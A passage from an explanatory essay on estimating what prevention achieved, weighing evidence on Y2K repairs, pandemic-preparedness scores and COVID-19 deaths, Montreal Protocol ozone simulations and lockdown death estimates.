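In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization. His order cited the organisation's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, political influence from member states, and unfairly high American payments. That March, the health department announced plans to cut about 10,000 jobs and move its emergency-preparedness agency into the CDC. It said the wider reorganisation would save $1.8 billion a year and reduce duplication. In August, it said it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the data showed that these vaccines failed to protect effectively against respiratory infections such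 as COVID-19 and flu.

These reasons concern cost, management and whether the protection works. None is that pandemics are unlikely or were never dangerous. Officials don't always give their real reasons, and some voters may accept such cuts because they think earlier warnings were exaggerated. But COVID-19 killed far too many people to be anything but a poor example of a quiet outcome making a threat look small. To blame the paradox for the cuts, a critic would need evidence that the people making them took successful prevention as a sign that there was little to prevent.

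## Comparing those who prepared with those who did not

Comparing people who took a precaution with people who didn't can help estimate what it achieved. If a storm hits ten towns that raised their sea walls and ten that didn't, the difference in their average damage is an estimate of what raising the walls prevented. Holland described this comparison of averages. It gives the right answer only if the towns faced similar risks and the precautions in one group didn't affect the other.

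Towns tend to build sea walls where the sea is most dangerous, so comparing their losses with those of other towns can make the walls seem less useful than they are. Suppose a storm costs the towns with new walls $4 million each and the other towns $5 million each. The difference is only $1 million per town. But if the towns with new walls would have lost $12 million each without them, the walls saved $8 million per town.

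Spillover can produce the same misleading figures even when the risks are equal. Suppose every town would have lost $12 million if nobody had prepared. The towns that built walls lost $4 million, and they also lent pumps and engineers to their neighbours, which lost $5 million. Comparing the two groups still suggests that preparing saved $1 million per town, when it actually saved $8 million in each town that prepared and $7 million in each town that did not. Spillover can also make a precaution look better than it is, as when a wall pushes floodwater onto the opposite bank and increases the damage to the town there.

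### The Year 2000 problem

The Year 2000 problem looks well suited to this method, because some countries spent heavily on repairs, others did little, and all faced the same deadline.

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save scarce memory. In 1999, a program calculating the age of a customer born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 99 and get 34. In 2000, it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. It might print the wrong age, reject the customer or stop working. Interest payments and expiry dates could go wrong in the same way. Engineers also worried about embedded systems, the chips inside equipment such as lifts and power station controls.

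An article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, describes the main repairs. The best was to store all four digits of the year. Where memory was too short for that, programmers could make a system treat 00 to 50 as years in the 2000s and 51 to 99 as years in the 1900s, which postponed the problem for half a century. If the fault was in a chip, somebody had to replace the hardware.

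The usual estimate of the worldwide cost is $500 billion. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) gives that figure, with $100 billion of it in the United States, while The Conversation puts the total at about $300 billion. These numbers are rough, and Quiggin suspects that even the official Australian figure of A$12 billion is too high, since the federal government spent only about A$544 million and was more thorough than most organisations. A firm that replaced an old computer early also got a better one, so only part of what it spent went towards avoiding the fault.

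Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Within an hour of midnight in New Zealand and Australia, the most serious reported failure was a bus ticket machine that stamped the wrong date. Later that month, managers of repair programmes from governments and large companies compared their experiences at a conference. By Umpleby's account, 80% of the failures were insignificant, 16% briefly interrupted a service and 4% interrupted one significantly. Some electrical equipment failed, but other power plants could easily cover the shortfall because so many organisations had switched machines off for the night.

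### The case that most of the money was wasted

Quiggin's main evidence is that people who did little about the millennium bug had few problems or none when they went back to work in January. Italy's official body for the bug first met in February 1999, and its head estimated, with months to go, that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italian organisations repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort thought they were doing even that badly. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. In Eastern Europe, according to Quiggin, people almost entirely ignored the problem, as did many small firms and schools in countries whose governments were spending heavily.

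Quiggin's other evidence comes from 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year and their software was already handling dates in 2000. Gartner, a consultancy that had helped to raise the alarm, expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% during the rest of 2000, as Quiggin reports in an earlier version of his paper. On that estimate, about two failures would follow for every one that occurred in 1999. Since nobody had reported a critical system failing that year, Quiggin concludes that the best forecast for 2000 was no critical failures, even without further repairs.

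A count of zero is less informative than that. By the rule of three, it is compatible with an underlying average of up to about three critical failures in 1999, and Gartner's proportions would then allow five or six more. This is far from the collapse of civilisation, so the calculation supports Quiggin against the most alarming predictions. But programmers had repaired many systems by 1999, which prevented some failures. Accounting software, which deals with next year's dates in advance, is also a poor guide to control equipment that reads only the current date. Quiggin replies that a device which depended on the date would have failed the first time somebody changed its battery and reset its clock. Even if he is right about all of this, the evidence from 1999 came too late to save the money that organisations had already spent.

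In surveys before the deadline, more than 70% of American companies reported that they had already experienced glitches from the date fault, although the public hadn't noticed. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, cited this in its final report. This is good evidence that the fault was real and common. It also supports Quiggin's recommendation to "fix on failure" for most systems, because companies had evidently fixed most of these glitches without inconveniencing anyone.

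Checking every device in advance makes sense for some kinds of machine but not others. Suppose a firm has 100 devices, two of which have the fault, and checking each device costs $1,000. Repairing a faulty one costs the same before or after it fails. Checking them all costs $100,000 and prevents two failures, so it pays only if the average failure would do more than $50,000 of damage. Damage that large is plausible for a power station's controls but unlikely for an office fax machine. Quiggin, writing 25 years after the event in *Y2K*, a blog post with replies to readers, recalls sitting on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and had no systems that relied critically on dates. The official advice still included checking its microwave ovens.

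Fixing things after they fail is much riskier when everything might fail at once, because a firm would then compete with every other firm for the same engineers. This fear was reasonable in 1997, but it was harder to defend once Gartner expected only a tenth of the failures to come on the first day.

### Why the unprepared escaped

Umpleby, a systems scientist at George Washington University, attended the conference in January 2000 and left with a different explanation for Italy. When the country's Year 2000 coordinator began calling the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies that needed Italian electricity and telephones to keep working had been helping the utilities with repairs, but apparently nobody had told the government.

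If this is true, Italy can't be counted as a country that did nothing, and its quiet New Year is weak evidence of what would have happened without repairs. But Umpleby says only that this seems to have happened. He doesn't name the utilities or describe the faults, and his informants had spent years running repair programmes, which gave them a reason to prefer this explanation to Quiggin's.

Some evidence from before the deadline supports it. In 1999 the US government had to decide whether to evacuate the families of its staff from the countries most at risk. American embassies questioned local utilities and multinational companies, and the companies said the utilities were in good shape. By November, officials expected very few serious disruptions anywhere. They ordered no evacuations, though they let staff and their families leave Russia and Ukraine if they wished. Quiggin's earlier paper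 mentions that Western governments quietly dropped evacuation plans for several Eastern European countries. Because those countries had made hardly any extra effort in the meantime, he treats this as a sign that the governments had stopped believing in the threat. Umpleby's account suggests that officials had learned about repairs they hadn't known of.

Russia and Ukraine also had help. In the spring of 1999, the systems monitoring their nuclear reactors were found to have the date fault. Unless someone repaired these systems, operators would have to shut the reactors down. A reactor stays hot for months after it shuts down and needs electricity to pump its cooling water. The countries' coal, oil and gas plants couldn't supply enough for both the reactors and the population, so homes would have gone short of power in winter. American and European organisations worked with local engineers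 to repair the essential equipment. The coal, oil and gas plants had date faults too, but their staff could run them by hand. This makes them a poor comparison for more automated plants elsewhere, which may not have had that option.

Organisations that started late could also use what others had learned. Engineers had to find the few vulnerable chips among a vast number of harmless ones. Those who began early published what they found, so latecomers could go straight to the faulty models. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems of most concern, which are common in power networks, pipelines and chemical plants. According to The Conversation, software companies also sent out patches worldwide, protecting customers who had never thought about the problem.

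How far this kind of spillover could reach depends on the system:

| System | Could work done elsewhere protect it? |
|---|---|
| Standard software, such as an operating system | Yes, once the maker issued a patch and the customer installed it |
| Standard equipment, such as a power station's control unit | Partly. A shared list identified faulty models, but somebody on site had to replace them |
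| A program that a bank wrote for its own use | Hardly at all. Somebody had to read or test that program |

Quiggin's comparison is strongest for programs that organisations wrote for themselves, because American patches could not repair, for example, a payroll program written in Milan. He also points out that countries with many old mainframe computers should have had the worst trouble. Umpleby's explanation covers utilities and key businesses, but neither writer shows what happened inside ordinary Italian banks and ministries. Programmers there may have fixed the dates quietly, repaired the damage in January, or found that the faults hardly mattered.

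### Could everyone have copied Italy?

Quiggin disputes the claim that unprepared countries "piggybacked" on the work of others. He thinks it contradicts the official story, in which every organisation had to check huge numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia didn't piggyback too, if doing so worked.

The first answer exposes a real inconsistency, but the official story could be the part that is wrong. Checking every device may have seemed necessary in 1997 but become unnecessary once the lists existed. A country that kept checking everything after that was wasting money, even though the first searches had been useful.

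The second answer is good advice for one country but fails if every country follows it. Suppose ten countries would each lose 50 if nobody dealt with the fault. Finding the vulnerable equipment costs 100, and once somebody has published the list, each country can make its repairs for 10. If one country searches and all ten repair, they spend 200 in total and avoid a loss of 500. If all ten search separately, they spend 1,100 to avoid the same loss. If all ten wait for a list, as Italy did, nobody searches and they lose the 500. No country would search for its own benefit alone, because it would spend 110 to save 50.

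Australia may therefore have spent too much even if the worldwide effort was worthwhile. Likewise, Italy's low spending doesn't prove that the United States could have spent as little, because Italy benefited from other countries' work, much as parents who skip a vaccine rely on other children having had it.

### Some repairs, or all of them?

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin accepts that organisations had to fix critical systems that depended on correct dates, and he agrees that the effort succeeded for large organisations with such systems. In his published paper, he says repairs prevented only relatively minor problems. Umpleby thinks unrepaired equipment would have seriously disrupted world trade, but he reports that fewer embedded systems were vulnerable than people had feared. Nobody at the conference said there had been more disruption than they expected.

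The evidence that repairs were needed comes mostly from particular critical systems. The Conversation says that code reviews and exercises gave ample evidence of much greater damage to come, but it doesn't describe any. A reader who replied to Quiggin's blog post had worked on software for medical laboratories and remembered finding faults that would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients in Queensland. Samples spoil and some tests are urgent, so a laboratory can't always wait for a repair. The recollection is anonymous, but it describes a real fault and explains how it could have hurt people.

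None of this shows that checking microwave ovens was worthwhile. Individual cases, such as the laboratory whose software needed repair or a small shop that wasted its money, can show only that some of the spending was worthwhile and some was not. To judge whether most of the $500 billion was wasted, as Quiggin claims, or well spent, we would need to know how much went on each kind of system. Quiggin complains that there was no proper evaluation, but its absence weakens his own conclusion as well as the official one.

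Programmers could have made a much better comparison than the one with Italy by copying a payment system, leaving its dates unrepaired, and running it with the clock set forward to January 2000. The copy would have faced the same risk as the original, and repairs elsewhere could not have protected it. Another of Quiggin's readers describes testing payment runs by rolling dates forward. If organisations had published how often unrepaired copies failed and how long the failures took to fix, economists could have estimated what the repairs were worth. The tests wouldn't have shown how failures in different organisations would combine, which was what people feared most.

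### Did better-prepared countries do better against COVID-19?

In October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first but went on to have a very high death toll, and critics asked whether such scores measured anything useful.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* examined deaths in the first half of 2020 and found slightly more deaths per million in countries that the index rated as better prepared, a weak correlation of 0.31. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared major European Union countries and the United Kingdom and found that the relationship reversed over time. Early in the pandemic, the higher scorers had more deaths per person, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end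 of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 the higher scorers had fewer deaths, with a correlation of −0.55.

Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute much of the puzzle to misclassified deaths, older populations and epidemics that began earlier. Age and timing are differences in risk. Misclassified deaths are a measurement problem that good preparation can make worse, because a country that tests widely and records causes of death properly will count more of its COVID-19 deaths. Countries with weaker systems have commonly undercounted theirs by a factor of 50 to 100.

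Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) does this for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021, and also adjusts for age. It divides each country's excess deaths by the number of COVID-19 deaths the country would have had if each of its age groups had died at the American rate. Suppose the American rates are 0.05% for people under 65 and 1% for everyone else. A country with a million people under 65 and 100,000 older people would have had 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 deaths at those rates. If it had 3,000 excess deaths, its ratio would be 2.

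Before the researchers adjusted for age, countries with higher scores had slightly more excess deaths (a correlation of 0.11, which could easily be chance). After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39. When the researchers also allowed for national income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79. They conclude that preparing for pandemics reduces deaths.

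Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either the share of people infected or the share of infected people who died. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all had low scores and did well on both measures. Trust in other people and in government mattered more. Assuming the link is causal, they estimate that infections worldwide would have been 40% lower if people everywhere had trusted each other at least as much as Danes do, and 13% lower if they had trusted their governments as much as Danes trust theirs.

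### Why the two studies disagree

Like Ledesma and colleagues, Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for age. They applied the adjustment to the death rate among infected people, and age explained 47% of the differences in that rate between countries. They also corrected for unreported deaths. Both teams took their estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle.

The teams did measure different outcomes. Deaths per person are infections per person multiplied by the share of infected people who die. If preparedness cut both factors by 10%, it would cut deaths by 19%. Ledesma and colleagues would be looking for that 19% effect, while Bollyky and colleagues would be looking for two separate 10% effects, each easier to miss. Excess deaths also include people who died of other causes because hospitals were overwhelmed.

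The teams also handled national income differently. Bollyky and colleagues first used income and other background factors to explain as much as they could of the differences between countries, then looked for a link between preparedness and the remaining differences. Rich countries tend to have higher preparedness scores, so if preparedness saves lives, the first step attributes some of its benefit to income. In a simple case where income accounts for half of the variation in scores, this method finds only half of the true effect. Ledesma and colleagues avoided this by including income and preparedness in the same calculation.

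However, Ledesma and colleagues allowed only for income in their main calculation, while Bollyky and colleagues also allowed for obesity, smoking, air pollution, population density, altitude and season. If countries with high preparedness scores had an advantage in some of these, Ledesma and colleagues would have attributed its effect to preparedness. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand had some of the lowest death ratios among rich countries. Ledesma and colleagues praise their strong and coordinated responses, but all three are islands, which can close their borders more easily than Belgium can.

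The most serious doubt about the later result is about the death figures. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates with those of the World Health Organization (WHO) or The Economist, the link between the overall score and deaths disappeared. The WHO and Economist estimates rely more heavily on reported deaths, so undercounting in poorly prepared countries could have hidden a real effect. But many countries lack reliable counts of all deaths, and IHME fills the gaps with a statistical model. If the model assumes more deaths in countries with weak institutions, and those countries also score low on the index, some of the correlation could come from the model.

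The result is also statistically weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures, so they set a strict threshold of 0.0009 for the p-value, the probability of finding a link at least this strong by chance. After the adjustment for income, the overall score had a p-value of 0.0015, narrowly missing the threshold. Even the unadjusted correlation was only −0.39, so scores account for about 15% of the variation in death ratios. The GHS Index website nevertheless describes the study as finding that the "vast majority" of countries with strong capacity had lower death rates than less prepared ones. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

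The index's "risk environment" category, which covers things like political stability, inequality and government effectiveness, did better. It passed the strict threshold and remained linked to lower deaths with all three sets of figures. This is broadly in line with Bollyky and colleagues' finding about trust, although they found no link for this category or for government effectiveness. Stockpiling masks doesn't build trust or improve a country's risk environment, and well-governed countries differ from badly governed ones in so many ways that neither study can show which differences saved lives.

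Both studies also compare countries that affected one another. A few well-prepared countries developed COVID-19 vaccines that people used worldwide, which narrowed the gap between prepared and unprepared countries and made preparation look less beneficial than it was. Rich countries also bought up early supplies and left others waiting, which widened the gap and made preparation look more beneficial. Nobody knows which effect was bigger, and adjusting for age or income doesn't remove either.

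The United States had only the 41st-lowest death ratio among the 57 rich countries in Ledesma and colleagues' study. Ledesma and colleagues blame conflicting state policies, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public. The index measured what the country was able to do, and Bollyky and colleagues note that its designers never meant it to predict the outcome of a pandemic. A country can have excellent laboratories and use them badly. The poor US result shows that laboratories weren't enough, but the country might have done even worse without them.

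## Modelling the world without the measure

Some precautions protect everyone, so there is no unprotected group to compare against. All countries share the ozone layer, so a treaty that protects it also protects countries that refuse to sign. To find out what such a measure achieved, researchers have to simulate a world without it.

For the town with the sea wall, engineers would build the simulation in four steps:

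1. They write equations for how wind and tide push water towards the town, over the wall and into the streets.
2. They run the model with the three-metre wall and check that it reproduces the water levels that gauges recorded during the storm.
3. They lower the wall in the model to one metre and change nothing else.
4. They run the same storm again and add up the damage.

The difference in damage between the two runs is the estimated benefit of the higher wall. The check in step 2 is necessary, but it tests the model only for the world with the wall. A model could match every gauge in the harbour and still be badly wrong about how water would move through streets that never flooded. Confidence in its predictions for those streets has to come from elsewhere, such as the physics of flowing water or records of floods in other towns.

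Step 3 includes an assumption about how people would have behaved. If residents behind the lower wall would have put out sandbags, a simulation that leaves out the sandbags overstates the higher wall's value.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, the layer of air that starts roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that burns skin. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. They hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last for decades and drift upwards. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone:

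Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer in this way.

Chemists can measure the speed of these reactions in a laboratory without knowing how much ozone has disappeared from the sky. But the early models left out the thin clouds that form in the polar stratosphere, where reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones. As a result, they did not predict that much of the ozone over Antarctica would vanish every spring, as British scientists reported in 1985. Two years later, measurements from a research aircraft showed that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose. A forecast made in 1980 would therefore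 have underestimated the ozone loss, and with it the value of any treaty to control CFCs.

### A world that kept using CFCs

Governments agreed to that treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated an atmosphere in which nobody regulated CFCs and similar chemicals, and production grew by 3% a year. In this "world avoided", the world has lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar losses last all year instead of returning each spring. Over the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years because the air has become cold enough for the kind of reactions that now occur over Antarctica. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

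In a draft of the same paper, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2008) explain that scientists had predicted massive ozone losses, governments had acted, and the losses had not occurred, so they wanted to know whether modern models still predicted them. The critic Tabarrok describes, who cited the ozone warnings as an exaggeration, would need to answer the same question.

The researchers had to model how ozone loss would change the atmosphere, not just add more chlorine to the present one. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing it cools the air and changes the winds. Those changes affect where the remaining ozone goes and how fast it breaks down. Prather and colleagues left these feedbacks out of an earlier simulation, so they stopped it once the global loss reached 10%.

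To check their model, Newman and colleagues ran it with the real historical levels of CFCs and compared the results with observations. The results matched well, although the model had slightly too much ozone and kept the air over Antarctica too cold for too long. They also ran the scenario without regulation through a simpler model with a very different design and got similar results. This makes it less likely that their findings depend on a mistake in one model's treatment of the winds. Agreement between the models doesn't support the 3% growth rate, because both used it.

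### Would production really have kept growing?

The growth rate is the weakest assumption. Growth of 3% a year is well below the 12–17% the industry achieved before 1974, but it still multiplies annual production by almost 15 between 1974 and 2065. Factories would have had to keep expanding while the ozone layer disappeared and people burned after a few minutes outdoors.

People in fact reacted long before that. According to the 2008 draft, public alarm at Molina and Rowland's discovery led to a ban on CFCs in spray cans by the late 1970s, which slowed the growth of CFCs about a decade before the treaty. Production was rising again by 1980 as refrigerators and foams used more of them. The scenario assumes that none of this happened and that nobody had warned of the danger, so it estimates the combined benefit of the science, the spray-can ban and the treaty. The treaty's share must be smaller,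 because some governments would probably have restricted CFCs without it.

The simulated loss of two-thirds of the ozone layer therefore shows what would have happened if nobody had ever reacted, which is not a realistic forecast. But the case for controlling CFCs doesn't depend on that figure. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say how high CFC levels would have gone, and they offer the simulation as a range of possible levels. A reader who thinks production would have grown more slowly can look at an earlier year in the simulation.

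An error in the growth rate mostly changes when the damage occurs. In their scenario, chlorine in the upper stratosphere reaches nine parts per billion in about 2019. With the growth of about 7% a year that Prather and colleagues assumed, it reaches that level in about 2002. Morgenstern and colleagues simulated an atmosphere with nine parts per billion and found ozone losses of more than 20% in both polar regions. Even constant production would have kept chlorine levels rising for decades, because the most common CFCs stay in the air for about 50 to 100 years.

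Chipperfield and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, simulated only the years up to 2013, using the weather that had occurred. They found that without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and the unusually cold Arctic winter of 2010–11 would have opened a deep hole over the Arctic too. These results are less dramatic than the loss of two-thirds of all ozone but easier to believe, because the growth assumption had to hold for only about 25 years.

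### Is the ozone layer recovering?

A single year's ozone hole is a poor test of the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The Antarctic ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons that year, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Chlorine levels change far too slowly to explain such a jump. In 2026 the weather systems that usually break up the polar vortex, a ring of wind that traps cold air over the Antarctic, were unusually weak.

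Newman told reporters that the 2026 hole, which reached 10.5 million square miles, could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. This claim is much smaller than the one in his 2009 paper, but it is better supported because it relies on chemical levels that scientists measured, not on a guess about how the industry would have grown.

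Since 2000, levels of these chemicals have fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The official 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if countries kept their existing policies.

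More recent estimates are less optimistic. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s. The full text of the next international assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

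### Three million deaths averted?

In spring 2020, governments across Europe closed schools, banned public events and ordered people to stay at home. Flaxman and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, estimated that such measures had averted 3.1 million deaths in 11 countries by 4 May. Most of the researchers worked at Imperial College London. Their method had four steps:

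1. They took the daily number of deaths, which *A comparative analysis of the effects of containment policies* notes was considered more reliable than the number of reported cases.
2. They worked backwards from deaths to infections, using estimates of how many infected people die and how long this takes.
3. They estimated R, the number of people whom each infected person infects on average. In the model, R could change only when a government introduced one of five measures: self-isolation of the sick, social distancing, a ban on public events, school closure or lockdown.
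4. For the world without measures, they kept R at its starting level and let the epidemic run, with fewer people left to infect as it spread.

Step 3 always attributes any fall in transmission to the measures. Suppose frightened people stay at home, and R falls steadily from 3 to 0.8 over two weeks. Halfway through, the government orders a lockdown that has no effect. A model that allows R to change only on the day of the order will produce an estimate that the lockdown reduced transmission by 73%, and it may fit the death figures quite well.

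Flaxman and colleagues put the effect of lockdown at 81%. They said, as quoted in *The coronavirus response*, that the separate effects of the other measures were "not identifiable" because governments had introduced them so close together. Soltesz and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, argued that the estimate for lockdown was unreliable too. Their main example was Sweden, where transmission fell without a lockdown. The model could fit this because it allowed the last measure in each country to have an extra effect there. Sweden's last measure was a ban on public events, so the ban appeared very effective, although similar bans seemed to do little elsewhere. Soltesz and colleagues concluded that the model was too flexible because it could fit the same deaths in several ways. The Imperial team defended its findings in a published reply.

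Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Effect estimates of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions are non-robust and highly model-dependent*. They compared the model with another from Imperial, in which R depended on how much people moved around. The second model fitted the data better, and in it lockdown appeared to have little or no benefit because R was already low when lockdown began. But this model has the opposite weakness. Lockdowns are one reason people move around less, so a model based on movement can hide some of their effect.

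In a commentary that shares the original's title, *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) objected that R also falls when people change their behaviour voluntarily, and falls automatically as fewer people remain to be infected. The automatic fall can't explain much of the drop in R that spring, because so few people had been infected. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that about 4% of people had caught the virus by early May, and a national antibody survey in Spain found about 5%. The objection about behaviour is much more serious.

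About 375 million people lived in the 11 countries. If 1% of infected people die, 3.1 million deaths require about 310 million infections, or more than four-fifths of the population, in about three months. People would have had to keep meeting as usual while hospitals turned away the dying. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge that people would have changed their behaviour without orders and that their scenario therefore overestimates deaths. Their range of 2.8 to 3.5 million doesn't include this uncertainty, because they calculated all of it as if nobody would react.

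Others used the result without that caveat. *The coronavirus response* repeats a report that the Belgian state cited the paper in a legal case to claim its policy had saved 120,000 lives. That is about 1% of Belgians, so the claim assumes that almost everyone would have caught the virus without the policy.

### What people did before they had to

A simple epidemic model shows how much the answer depends on voluntary behaviour. If R would stay the same apart from the effect of growing immunity, the share of people infected by the end, z, satisfies

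z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

Suppose a country has 10 million people, the virus kills 1% of those it infects, and a lockdown limits deaths to 5,000 until a vaccine arrives. The table shows how many deaths the lockdown prevents under three assumptions about what people would have done without it.

| Behaviour without a lockdown | R | Share infected | Deaths without lockdown | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
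| Life continues as normal | 3 | 94% | 94,000 | 89,000 |
| People halve their contacts | 1.5 | 58% | 58,000 | 53,000 |
| People cut contacts by 60% | 1.2 | 31% | 31,000 | 26,000 |

Every row has the same virus, lockdown and recorded deaths, yet the estimated benefit varies more than threefold. Real behaviour is less steady, since people take more care when deaths rise and relax when deaths fall.

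*Fear, lockdown, and diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2021) measured how much Americans changed their behaviour without being ordered to. It used mobile phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million businesses and compared neighbouring places with different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, but legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. People began staying away before the orders came, and stayed away more where more people had died. They also switched from crowded shops to quieter ones. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only modestly.

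This is strong evidence that a model shouldn't assume life would have continued as normal without a lockdown. It doesn't show that lockdowns prevented only about an eighth of infections, because the study measured visits to shops, not infections, and did not cover parties or contacts at work. Comparing neighbouring places can also miss part of a lockdown order's effect if people across the border hear about it and become more careful.

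A country that relies on voluntary caution may also control the epidemic later and with more deaths, if people stay at home only after their neighbours start dying. But a fair comparison has to treat the harms of lockdown in the same way as its benefits. If most customers would have stayed away anyway, lockdown orders caused only a small part of businesses' losses.

### A review that found almost no effect

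Three economists, Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2022), reached almost the opposite conclusion to Flaxman's in *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns on COVID-19 Mortality*. They combined studies comparing places with stricter and looser rules, and estimated that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States in spring 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by 0.2%. They revised the estimate to 3.2% in a 2023 version.

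Critics attacked the review's choice of studies and its definition of a lockdown, which included any compulsory measure. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial group, pointed out that under this definition the United Kingdom had been in lockdown continuously since March 2020. Other critics noted that a single study had most of the weight in the 0.2% average and that the review had left out epidemic simulations.

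Leaving out simulations is defensible, because including one like Flaxman's would have treated its assumption about behaviour as a finding in the average. But the remaining studies have the same problem as a comparison of towns with and without sea walls. Governments often imposed their strictest rules where the outbreak was worst, just as towns tend to build walls where flooding is most likely.

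The 0.2% and the 3.1 million also measure different things. The review compared compulsory rules with recommendations, in countries where people were already avoiding each other. Flaxman and colleagues compared all the measures with a world where nobody changed anything. A lockdown could add little to what frightened people were already doing, even if the lockdown, the advice and the fear together saved a very large number of lives.

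The evidence on particular measures remains weak. In *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality*, a study of nine measures in 130 countries, Stokes, Turner and colleagues (2022) treated the measures' general effect on transmission as proven but said that their relative effects on deaths were not well established.

### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, from November 2025, rejects the criticism that the UK's four governments were wrong to impose a lockdown on 23 March 2020. It finds that they acted "too little, too late", and that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The British Medical Association's article *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* gives this as a 48% reduction in first-wave deaths.

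This counterfactual is more modest than Flaxman's because it moves the lockdown by a week instead of removing every measure for months. If infections double every three and a half days, they quadruple in a week, so locking down seven days earlier would, very roughly, prevent about three-quarters of the deaths. The model's 48% reduction implies that infections only about doubled in that week, so it seems to include some slowing after 16 March, when the government began advising people to keep their distance.

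The figure comes from modelling by Ferguson's team. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that the professors Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. The figure matches a result from the Imperial group. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock and colleagues, 2021) estimated that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. The range around the 25,600 was 15,900 to 38,400, so an earlier lockdown could have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. The Inquiry's summary gives only the single figure, so Heneghan and Jefferson have a point about the presentation.

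Even 10,000 deaths would justify criticism of the delay if ministers had good reason at the time to act sooner. The Inquiry says that by 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. The model can't show whether people would have obeyed an order on 16 March as well as they did a week later, when more had died.

The Inquiry also thinks that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that these could have been voluntary steps, such as social distancing and isolating households where somebody had symptoms. The idea is plausible, given how readily people changed their behaviour, but it has less support than the claim that an earlier lockdown would have saved lives, because it relies on a model to predict that advice alone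 would have controlled the epidemic when most people had seen few signs of it. For the autumn, the Inquiry can compare Scotland with England. It credits Scotland's quick local restrictions with avoiding a nationwide lockdown there, while England imposed weaker ones and locked down in November.

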